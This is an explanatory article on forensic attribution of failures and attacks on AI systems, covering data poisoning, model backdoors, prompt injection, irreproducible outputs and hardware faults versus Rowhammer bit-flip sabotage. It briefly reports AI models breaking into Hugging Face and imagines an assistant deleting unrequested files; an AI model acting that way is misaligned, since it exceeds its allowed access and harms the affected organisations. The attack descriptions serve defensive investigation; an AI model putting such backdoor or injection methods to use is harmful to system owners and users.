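# Forensic attribution of attacks on AI systems: why the culprit is often never identified

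## What does it mean to attribute an attack on an AI system?

Forensic attribution of an attack on an AI system means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, what caused an incident and who was responsible. The incident might be a chatbot that starts recommending a fraudulent investment, a coding assistant that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, or a model that misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. Any of these could come from an attack, a bad training run, a faulty chip or a badly worded instruction, and these causes can look alike from the outside.

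Attribution belongs to digital forensics, the discipline of collecting, authenticating and analysing evidence from computers so that courts will accept it. Baggili and Behzadan (2019) named the AI branch and gave it its first working definition in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, which covers digital evidence "pertaining to failures in AI-enabled systems". They listed five questions for it to answer: what sequence of events led to the failure, whether malicious actions caused it, which party is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. They also wanted the answers to meet the test US courts have applied to expert evidence since 1993, which considers whether the method has been tested, what its known error rate is, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

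Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, started from a different suspect, an AI system that is "malicious by design". In their example, someone acquires a delivery drone, alters it so that it drops its parcel on a person, and then resets it. The investigator has to work out whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. The perpetrator in this example controls the system, but when someone attacks another person's system, the owner is the victim and the attacker may be anywhere. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, add that the 2019 definition misses another kind of case, in which nothing failed and a criminal used a working AI system as a tool.

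### The parts of an AI system, and how outside material reaches them

An AI system is rarely one organisation's product. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application on top. Outside material comes in at each handover.

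A model learns from examples called training data. Developers need so many examples that they scrape them from a wide range of public websites. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and a listed site can change hands before the developer downloads from it. In later stages of training, many people may write example answers or compare answers from the model. Planting harmful examples at any of these stages is data poisoning.

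Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most companies that build on a large model get it from a third party and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A supplier can therefore pass on behaviour hidden in the weights, and researchers have found that such behaviour can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

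The model runs inside ordinary software. The system prompt holds the application developer's standing instructions, which usually come before the rest of the model's input. The retrieval store is the collection of documents that the system searches when preparing its answers. Its contents change over time and often come from web pages or databases that the company does not control. Tools let the model run code, send messages or make payments, and a system that takes such actions over many steps is called an agent. The weak point is that the model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text in a single stream. An outsider who can get text into a retrieved document, or onto a web page that an agent reads, can therefore hide instructions there for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection.

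An AI system can also fail because of errors in the chips it runs on. Baggili and Behzadan listed random bit flips from cosmic rays as a possible source of serious failures, and attackers can cause similar errors deliberately. The NIST taxonomy describes "rowhammer", an attack in which an unprivileged program running on the same machine exploits disturbance errors in the machine's memory chips.

### Two things called a back door

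The word "backdoor" causes confusion in this field because computer security and machine learning use it for different things. NIST's computer-security glossary gives the older sense, "an undocumented way of gaining access". Using a stolen service password to bypass the logged entry points is also back-door access. In machine learning, a model backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a small square of white pixels in a picture makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker chose.

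Back-door access to a system and a backdoor in a model leave different evidence. Back-door access shows up in logins, network traffic and credentials. A model backdoor is in the weights, and using it doesn't have to leave any sign of a break-in, because the person using it can type the trigger into the ordinary input box like any other user.

An intrusion and a model backdoor can also occur together. An intruder with a stolen password might alter a training set, and the next training run would then build the hidden behaviour into the model. Finding the backdoor explains the model's behaviour but not the intrusion. If investigators find only the stolen password, they still have to show that the model changed as a result.

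### The ladder of questions

"Who did it?" is really several questions, and an investigation can stall on any of them. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design for recording what groups of agents do, separate what occurred, what brought it about and who is answerable. They argue that each carries its own standard of evidence and that regulators and courts need the last. For attacks on AI systems a finer division is more useful:

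1. Was there an attack, or a fault? This takes a comparison between what the system did and what it should have done with the same inputs, plus any sign that only a deliberate act would explain.
2. What was the immediate cause? The evidence is the training data, the weights, and the exact text the model had in front of it at the time.
3. Where was the entry point, the place where the harmful data or command first came in? Download records, access logs and version histories bear on this.
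4. Which account or machine did the intruder use? Login records, network addresses and the billing records of the company hosting the model may show it.
5. Which person or organisation was behind it? Here investigators need evidence from outside the system, such as the history of earlier attacks, informants or intelligence.
6. Who is legally responsible? That depends on statutes and contracts as well as on the facts.

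The most basic question, whether an attack happened at all, is harder than it looks. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay on conventional computer attacks, Lin gives the example of a missile that misses because its operator aimed it at a shadow, so the computer responded correctly to a bad input. Misbehaviour can also come from a flaw that somebody introduced into the program by accident. Lin adds that investigators often presume malice from the type of misbehaviour alone, long before they have a suspect.

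Developers still find good training settings largely by trying many and keeping the best, so, as Staeves and colleagues argue, nobody can reliably trace a training choice back to an intention. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone put a property there or it emerged on its own. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore treats "benign but harmful" behaviour as the null hypothesis, meaning that the model worked as built and nobody attacked it, but its output still did damage.

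Lin's essay is the better guide to the upper part of the ladder, and most of its argument rests on one invented case. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, aged 84. Someone had broken into her computer through another one in Greece, where George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, was at the keyboard. The group's leader is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service, and the officer had complained to him over dinner about activity at the San Francisco facility.

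Technical forensics can find Karen's computer and, with luck and a search warrant, the one in Greece. Forensics alone cannot show that George was using it, because someone else may have stolen his login. In Lin's example, a question George posted in a private online forum eight days before the attack points to him, and investigators know about it only because an intelligence agency had infiltrated the forum. Identifying George still leaves open whether Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is responsible. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for each, and that choosing among them is as much a matter of policy and politics as of fact.

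AI agents add another link to this chain. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images from before and after each action to see what traces it left. They describe the central problem as distinguishing what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended". The agent's actions are fairly easy to establish, because OpenClaw stores full session transcripts on the user's machine, including the model's written reasoning and every tool call.

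Reconstructing what an AI agent did is easier than identifying the user input that led to it. The model helps choose each step, so the same input can leave different traces, and an investigator cannot simply infer the request from the result. Staeves and colleagues similarly judge that established techniques can reconstruct an agent's actions, but that linking those actions to a user's input requires techniques that do not yet exist.

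A more mundane obstacle to identifying the account behind an agent is that the evidence is split between two parties. The victim sees the agent's behaviour, while the company hosting the model has the logs that tie a session to a customer. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a victim's report gives the hosting company no efficient way to find the right session among the many it is running. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an agent, but did not learn whose it was until the following week (The Korea Times, *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026).

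### Why the technical tools stop partway up

Most tools built specially for AI systems help investigators find an attack's cause and entry point. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to a given output. Investigators can also compare a suspect model's weights with a known good copy, or replay the recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs. At best, such a tool shows that certain examples in a certain file produced the behaviour, but not who wrote them.

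Baggili and Behzadan imagined a tool that would identify the type and the makers of a malicious model. They called it "model ballistics", by analogy with matching a bullet to a gun and its owner. Lin's remarks on fingerprints and typing rhythms suggest a problem with this idea. Such a signature shows that the same person was at work twice, but it provides a name only if that person is already in someone's database.

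Difficulty also does not simply rise with each step of the ladder. Staeves and colleagues paired the questions an investigator might ask with the traces that could answer them, and judged whether current methods suffice for each pair. Ordinary methods can establish where a dataset came from and whether someone swapped the model during deployment. Finding tampering inside a large training set requires adapted methods, because there is too much data to inspect by hand and automatic anomaly detection is too unreliable. Predicting how a given dataset will affect the model trained on it requires new methods. The worst gap is therefore in establishing the immediate cause, near the bottom of the ladder. These are the researchers' own judgements, and they tried their catalogue on only one real investigation, but the pattern fits what the other work describes.

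Their classification lists "determining accountability" among the questions that established techniques can answer, but they mean the accountability of the company that built or ran the system. Their test case was the US investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, in which investigators determined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver. Of the 30 AI-related items in the public file, only four recorded what the car sensed or decided. Nearly all the rest were company documents such as procedures, training rules and audits. Such documents can establish who neglected a duty, but they are much less help in identifying an outsider who attacked the system.

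### One incident, three investigators

How far an attribution can go depends heavily on what the investigator can examine, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their account of the field around three levels of access. White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and the records of how it was made. Grey-box access means having the logs, prompts, retrieval store and settings around the model, but not its weights or training data. Black-box access means seeing only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. The NIST taxonomy uses the same labels to describe how much an attacker knows. Investigators often have a mix, such as the weights without the training data, so the levels are only approximate.

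An invented incident illustrates the levels of attribution. A financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the customers' histories and a tool for executing transactions that is guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the tool's authorisation.

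The firm has grey-box access. It freezes the retrieval store and lines up prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy logs. A suspicious entry in the store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and the policy checks ran as configured. The firm rules out both as the cause without identifying another, and reports its finding with medium confidence. The provider, the company that hosts the model and keeps its logs, has white-box access. It uses training-data attribution to connect the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set, with high confidence.

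The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over. It builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and can use it to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. However, the regulator cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in the inputs it received. By then the provider has updated the model, so the regulator cannot examine the version that caused the harm, and its conclusion carries low confidence.

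Since the case is fictional, its confidence levels are invented, not measured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat training-data attribution as an indicator of cause, not proof, and nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. The reasoning about access still holds. The training data and weights, which last longest and often explain the most, usually stay with the provider, while much of what the affected firm could have captured disappears quickly unless somebody was already recording it.

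Even the provider's high-confidence answer identifies only the immediate cause, the poisoned examples. None of the three investigators learns which account added them or who was using it. The firm can include the provider's finding in its own report only if the provider cooperates, and no standard procedure obliges a provider to disclose such evidence. The provider would also be reporting a fault in data that it holds itself. Sardianos and colleagues describe the general difficulty in their work on groups of agents, where the record "is produced by the suspects".

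## Why can investigators often not make the failure happen again?

Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the recorded inputs. If the failure recurs, they remove the suspect document or restore the previous version of the model, and run the system again. If the failure then disappears, whatever they removed or replaced was probably part of the cause. Engineers debug ordinary software this way because the same inputs usually give the same result. A language model often gives different results from the same inputs, for several reasons.

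### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token. At ordinary settings, the same question gets a differently worded answer each time, and occasionally one with different content.

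The randomness comes from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. When Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, re-ran requests with the original seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. But an investigator who has only a saved conversation doesn't have the seed. Setting the temperature to zero isn't always possible either. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests.

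### Sums that depend on other people's requests

Even at temperature zero the answers vary. The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so with three digits 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of addition therefore matters:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because the 0.1 vanishes when the computer adds it to the huge number.
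- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1, because the huge numbers cancel first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

The order of the sums can change between two runs of the same model because the server processes requests from many users together to save time, and the chip divides up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. People often blame the chip's parallel threads instead, since these might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because a server that processes exactly the same batch twice gets exactly the same numbers. The model's answer therefore depends partly on how busy the server was at that moment, which can't be recovered from a record of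 the victim's own conversation.

The lab measured the effect by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is trivial, but when an agent is choosing its next tool, a single different token can change the rest of the session.

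The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the model slower, and a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown from about 62% to about 34% for one widely used open-source server, according to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Reproducible serving is possible, but a provider has to accept the slowdown on every request in case somebody later needs to replay one. The replay may also need the same hardware, since *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that outputs can still diverge between chip types, and between different numbers of chips, even with the same weights, prompt and software.

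Investigators can sometimes check a recorded answer without reproducing the failure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's models produced outputs that differed at only a small number of token positions. An investigator can therefore feed the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and check how far each token is from what the copy would have chosen with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues built such a test, which could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether a provider had swapped in a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. The test needs a copy of the weights, though, which the victim of an incident usually lacks, and it shows only whether the recorded answer came from the system the provider claims to have run.

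### A system that has changed since

Replay also assumes that the system hasn't changed since the failure. Providers usually let customers request a fixed version of a model, which suggests that the model will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested this by sending the single letter "x" every hour, for more than four months, to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models). They recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. Because these probabilities vary between requests, they compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps.

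The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Without confirmed changes to check against, some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also can't tell new weights from a new chip or a software upgrade, and it works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those on one large marketplace. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes the need for probabilities by searching for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model visibly shifts the answers. Either test helps an investigator only if somebody was running it before the incident.

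Some of these changes are themselves the incident. Chauvin and colleagues describe three occasions in 2025 when the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Company accounts attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Once the company restores the old prompt, a replay will not reproduce the failure.

A single model name can also cover more than one model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that had changed answers without users being able to see why, and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such a switch isn't always shown in the answer itself. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks in which the system switched models partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so anyone who had saved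 only the responses would have attributed some of them to the wrong model. On a support page for its Opus 5 models, Anthropic says the checks behind such switches cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web results, so text the user never typed can change which model answers.

Failures by agents are even harder to reproduce, because agents' records change as they work. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even when they held fixed every condition they controlled. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. The configuration files and folder layouts were the same each time, but the model's reasoning, tool choices and notes to itself varied. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text it assembles for the model at each step. Investigators can partly rebuild an old memory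 file from the edits the agent logged, but they can't recover edits the user made by hand. They also can't fully restore a retrieval store that has gained or lost documents since the incident, unless somebody kept a dated copy.

Even a complete transcript may not replay faithfully. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that work only in the account that produced them, or in one linked to it. If an investigator replays a stored conversation from another account, Anthropic drops the blocks before the model receives them, and the request still succeeds. The response lists what is missing only if the developer has turned on an optional setting, so a laboratory could easily test the wrong input without noticing.

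### How many replays are enough?

Suppose that a failure strikes a share *p* of requests at random. One replay comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent replays all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, that second number has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of requests that fail | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
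|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 |

Eight answers in 1,000 is 0.8%, so someone trying to reproduce the "New York City" answer would need about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. By the same formula, an investigator who sees no failure in 100 replays can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Seeing the failure once doesn't identify its cause, either. To show that a particular document was responsible, the investigator has to remove it and run enough replays without a failure that luck is an unlikely explanation. If the failure rate is 0.8%, that means another 373 replays. This is easy for a chatbot, but for an agent whose sessions last an hour, 30,000 replays would take almost three and a half years of running time. Many copies of the agent could share the work, but each would need its own convincing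 copy of the email accounts, websites and files that the agent was using.

The arithmetic also assumes that every replay is an independent draw from the conditions in which the failure happened. If the failure needs a particular server or software state that the replays never include, its rate in the laboratory is zero, and more attempts will not reproduce it.

### Three bugs at once: Anthropic in August 2025

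The best-documented example involved no attacker. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the trouble to three separate bugs with overlapping effects.

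The first began on 5 August, when the company's routing software started sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

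The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

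The third was the hardest to find. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) they rewrote that part of the code and, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a fast approximate search for the likeliest tokens returned completely wrong results. The failure depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

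Anthropic confirmed this bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September because user reports fitted the pattern. On Sonnet 4, engineers never reproduced the bug despite extensive investigation, but they reversed the change anyway as a precaution. The other two bugs had also affected Sonnet 4 in those weeks, so it would be hard to say how much of any improvement came from that reversal.

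The table above helps explain the confusion. At the worst hour, 18 independent replays would probably have exposed the routing bug. Three weeks earlier, it would have taken 373. On Google's cloud service, where the same bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, it would have taken about 750,000. Sticky routing added to the confusion because one person's repeated attempts were not independent, so some users met the problem again and again while others never saw it.

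Anthropic had the weights, the server logs and the people who had made the changes, which is more than almost any outside investigator would have. But its privacy rules limit when staff can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so its engineers often could not examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company's standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

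### What a failed replay does and does not show

Replays that never reproduce the failure give an upper bound on how often it occurs under the conditions the investigator tested. The original report may still be correct, and the replays alone don't indicate whether the cause was an accident or an attack. A bug that needs an unusual server state won't reappear, and neither will an attack that relied on a web page its author has since taken down.

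The exception is a model backdoor, because the hidden behaviour is in the weights. Replaying the exact input, including the trigger, on the same weights should reproduce the failure about as often as the trigger normally works. If many replays don't reproduce it, that is evidence against a backdoor. But this test is only valid if the weights are the same, which usually only the provider can confirm.

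A successful replay also needs careful interpretation, because the same symptom can have different causes. After users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in autumn 2025, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large cause. One of the smaller causes was a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This looks much like the stray Thai and Chinese characters at Anthropic, but it came from a different mistake in a different company's code.

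Investigators can sometimes learn about a failure without reproducing it. One bug behind a second round of complaints about Claude Code, in spring 2026, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff at first, and finding the cause took over a week. Meanwhile Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, had analysed 6,852 saved session files and found that Claude was increasingly editing code without researching it first. InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the company's account, although the account did not confirm all her claims. She could show from the saved files alone that Claude's behaviour had changed, but Anthropic had to go through its own changes to find out why.

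The most useful record may be which machine handled the request. After the Codex complaints, OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. Without that link, a replay will probably run on a different chip, and if the original chip was faulty, replays will not reproduce the failure.

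## Can a hardware fault be told from sabotage?

A faulty chip can corrupt an AI system's work without crashing it or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it can do much the same damage as tampering. A bit in a model's weights might flip because a memory cell was weak or because someone sharing the machine made it flip, and the altered number is the same in both cases. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built into hardware, simulated both circuits stuck at one value and single flipped bits in stored settings because each "could plausibly result from either a deliberate attack or a defect". Investigators therefore have to rely mostly on where the error appeared, whether it came back, and who else was using the machine.

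### Faults that come and go

A transient fault happens once, for example when a particle from cosmic radiation strikes a circuit, and the chip then works normally. A permanent fault stays, and the simplest example is a wire stuck at 0 or 1. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that appears only under some conditions. For example, a transistor that has become slightly slow may deliver its result in time at one voltage or temperature and too late at another. Some defects also need particular input data to trigger them.

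Hardware corruption is routine in large training jobs. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million compute chips in Google's data centres are defective despite having passed factory tests, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently produce wrong results, and at that rate a training cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

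### Why the chip's own checks miss it

Server memory often uses error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data to detect changes. The common version repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. If three or more flip, it may repair the block wrongly and pass the result on as good data.

ECC also can't catch a mistake made during a calculation, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out. When an arithmetic unit produces a wrong number, the memory stores it with valid check bits, so ECC detects no error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes such a gap in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. When a GPU runs a model compressed to 8-bit integers,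 the registers that add up the products have no error checking. The researchers flipped one high-order bit in such a sum in a medical language model, and the text of its answers changed for 85% of the questions it had answered correctly without the fault.

Software can check the arithmetic instead. Napolean and colleagues built a program that tests each matrix multiplication after it finishes and, if the test fails, works out which numbers are wrong and by exactly how much. A record of these errors for each device would be very useful to an investigator. But the protection reduced the medical model's throughput by 30%. They also found that repeating the multiplication was faster than locating and repairing the error, so an operator who only wants the right answer has a reason to skip the diagnosis.

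### Why a suspect chip passes its tests

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that seem most worth studying. According to Mitra and colleagues, the manufacturers could not make 36% of the returned chips fail, and another 7% were damaged in transit. For logistical, technical and legal reasons, manufacturers often can't run Google's full workloads, so they rerun their factory tests at harsher settings, which can also make healthy chips fail. When a system of several chips fails, Google may have to send all of them, so some returned chips were probably never faulty.

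Even a defective chip makes errors rarely. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective AI chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. If errors arrived at random at that rate, a day-long bench test would have about a 2% chance of catching one, and the test would have to run for about 136 days to have a 95% chance. Real errors come in clusters, and a well-chosen test can provoke them sooner, but a clean result from a short test is still weak evidence that the chip is healthy.

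Watching a chip closely can also suppress the fault. When Ma and colleagues compared a faulty machine with a healthy one after every small stage of the calculation, errors were very rare over 4,000 training steps. When they compared them only once per step, the same machine showed errors at every step. They suspect that the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chips, and that this particular fault needed a heavy load to appear.

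### What a faulty machine does to a model

Ma and colleagues compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption with 15 healthy ones. They fixed the order of every calculation, so all the healthy machines gave identical results and any difference on a faulty one came from its hardware. In the most detailed comparison, three of the 15 faulty machines made no errors, while the worst one got nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. During training from scratch, the loss (the measure of error that engineers watch) stayed almost identical on healthy and faulty machines, even though the model's weights drifted apart.

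One hardware fault produced a result that could easily pass for sabotage. After further training on a faulty machine, a model scored zero on a reading test, while the same model trained on a healthy machine scored 91%. A burst of errors near the end of the training run had left the model too little time to recover. The same faulty machine produced normal models for a mathematics test and another set of questions, so an investigator who saw only one job ruined might reasonably suspect that somebody had chosen the target.

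This was a small sample, and each model trained on one machine, where damage is easier to see than in a large cluster. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, collected over 6,000 of the resulting error patterns, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 language models. Depending on the configuration, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the fault-free result. Many of the others crashed, but some finished normally and produced a worse model. Even models whose loss returned to normal did somewhat worse on later language tests.

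The delay between a fault and its effect makes investigation harder. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors elsewhere caused bigger jumps that faded. By the time somebody notices the damage, the step that caused it may be thousands of steps in the past. *TrainSDC* proposes calculating queries and keys twice and comparing the results, with lighter checks elsewhere, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to running time. A mismatch would also show an investigator when the fault happened, if somebody logged it.

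A sudden jump in the loss doesn't prove a hardware fault, because jumps also occur in healthy training. When an update looks abnormal, Altenbernd and colleagues recompute that step. A healthy machine given the same data and weights should produce the same update, so a different result suggests a hardware fault. Recomputing also helps distinguish bad hardware from bad data, since a harmful training example would cause the same jump both times. But a permanent fault could repeat too, so the second calculation should run on another machine.

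### The pattern a broken circuit leaves

Some evidence comes from the corrupted numbers themselves. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, forcing one signal at a time to stay at 0 or 1 while the simulated chip ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million simulator-hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing some 600 million wrong values.

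Of the wrong values, 50.68% were zero, usually because the fault had stopped a calculation from happening. Only 1.01% were infinity or "not a number", the values that monitoring software commonly looks for. The rest were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of those had just one bit flipped. The errors also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every 4, 8 or 16 positions, probably because one circuit serves several parallel calculations.

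A broken arithmetic or control circuit in a GPU would therefore tend to leave zeros, several wrong bits per number, and regularly spaced errors. A single flipped bit in a stored weight fits this pattern poorly and suggests a problem in memory, which could be a defect rather than an attack. The simulation covered only signals stuck at one value, so slow transistors and particle strikes may leave different traces.

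### Flipping bits on purpose

Rowhammer, which the NIST taxonomy describes, is the best-studied way to flip memory bits deliberately from software. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, which cloud companies also rent out. The attack produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip in the most significant exponent bit of a weight, which changes the weight's size enormously, reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The attacker needed only ordinary user rights, but had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction (ECC) had to be off. Some customers turn it off because it uses memory and slows the card.

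*GPUBreach* (2026) went further on the same type of card, again with ECC off, using bit flips to gain control over the card's memory. An intruder with that control can rewrite weights directly, so the changes need not resemble hardware errors.

NVIDIA's main advice was to turn ECC on, and for a time this was enough. Then Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. Most were single flips that ECC would repair, but some blocks contained two or three. With ECC on, their A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, each crashing the card, and they took over the computer it was in. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

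The attack caused no bit flips on the GPUs Lin and colleagues tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-centre chips such as the H100, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The demonstrated risk is therefore mainly to people who run models on shared or rented workstation cards, and much less to the clusters that train the largest models. For the vulnerable cards, the researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that tracks how often programs open each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both would need new hardware designs, and stronger error correction would use more storage and bandwidth.

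### Testing the clues

A flip in a damaging location is weak evidence of sabotage, because investigators hear only about flips that do damage. The *GPUHammer* attack hit the most harmful bit of a weight, and Tung and colleagues found that broken circuits disturb the exponent bits least often. But when Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn during training, only the exponent bits had a measurable effect, so an accident serious enough to investigate would probably involve one too. The part of the chip affected is a better clue, since Rowhammer disturbs memory but not the arithmetic circuits. If the stored weights are intact but the arithmetic is wrong, Rowhammer is an unlikely explanation.

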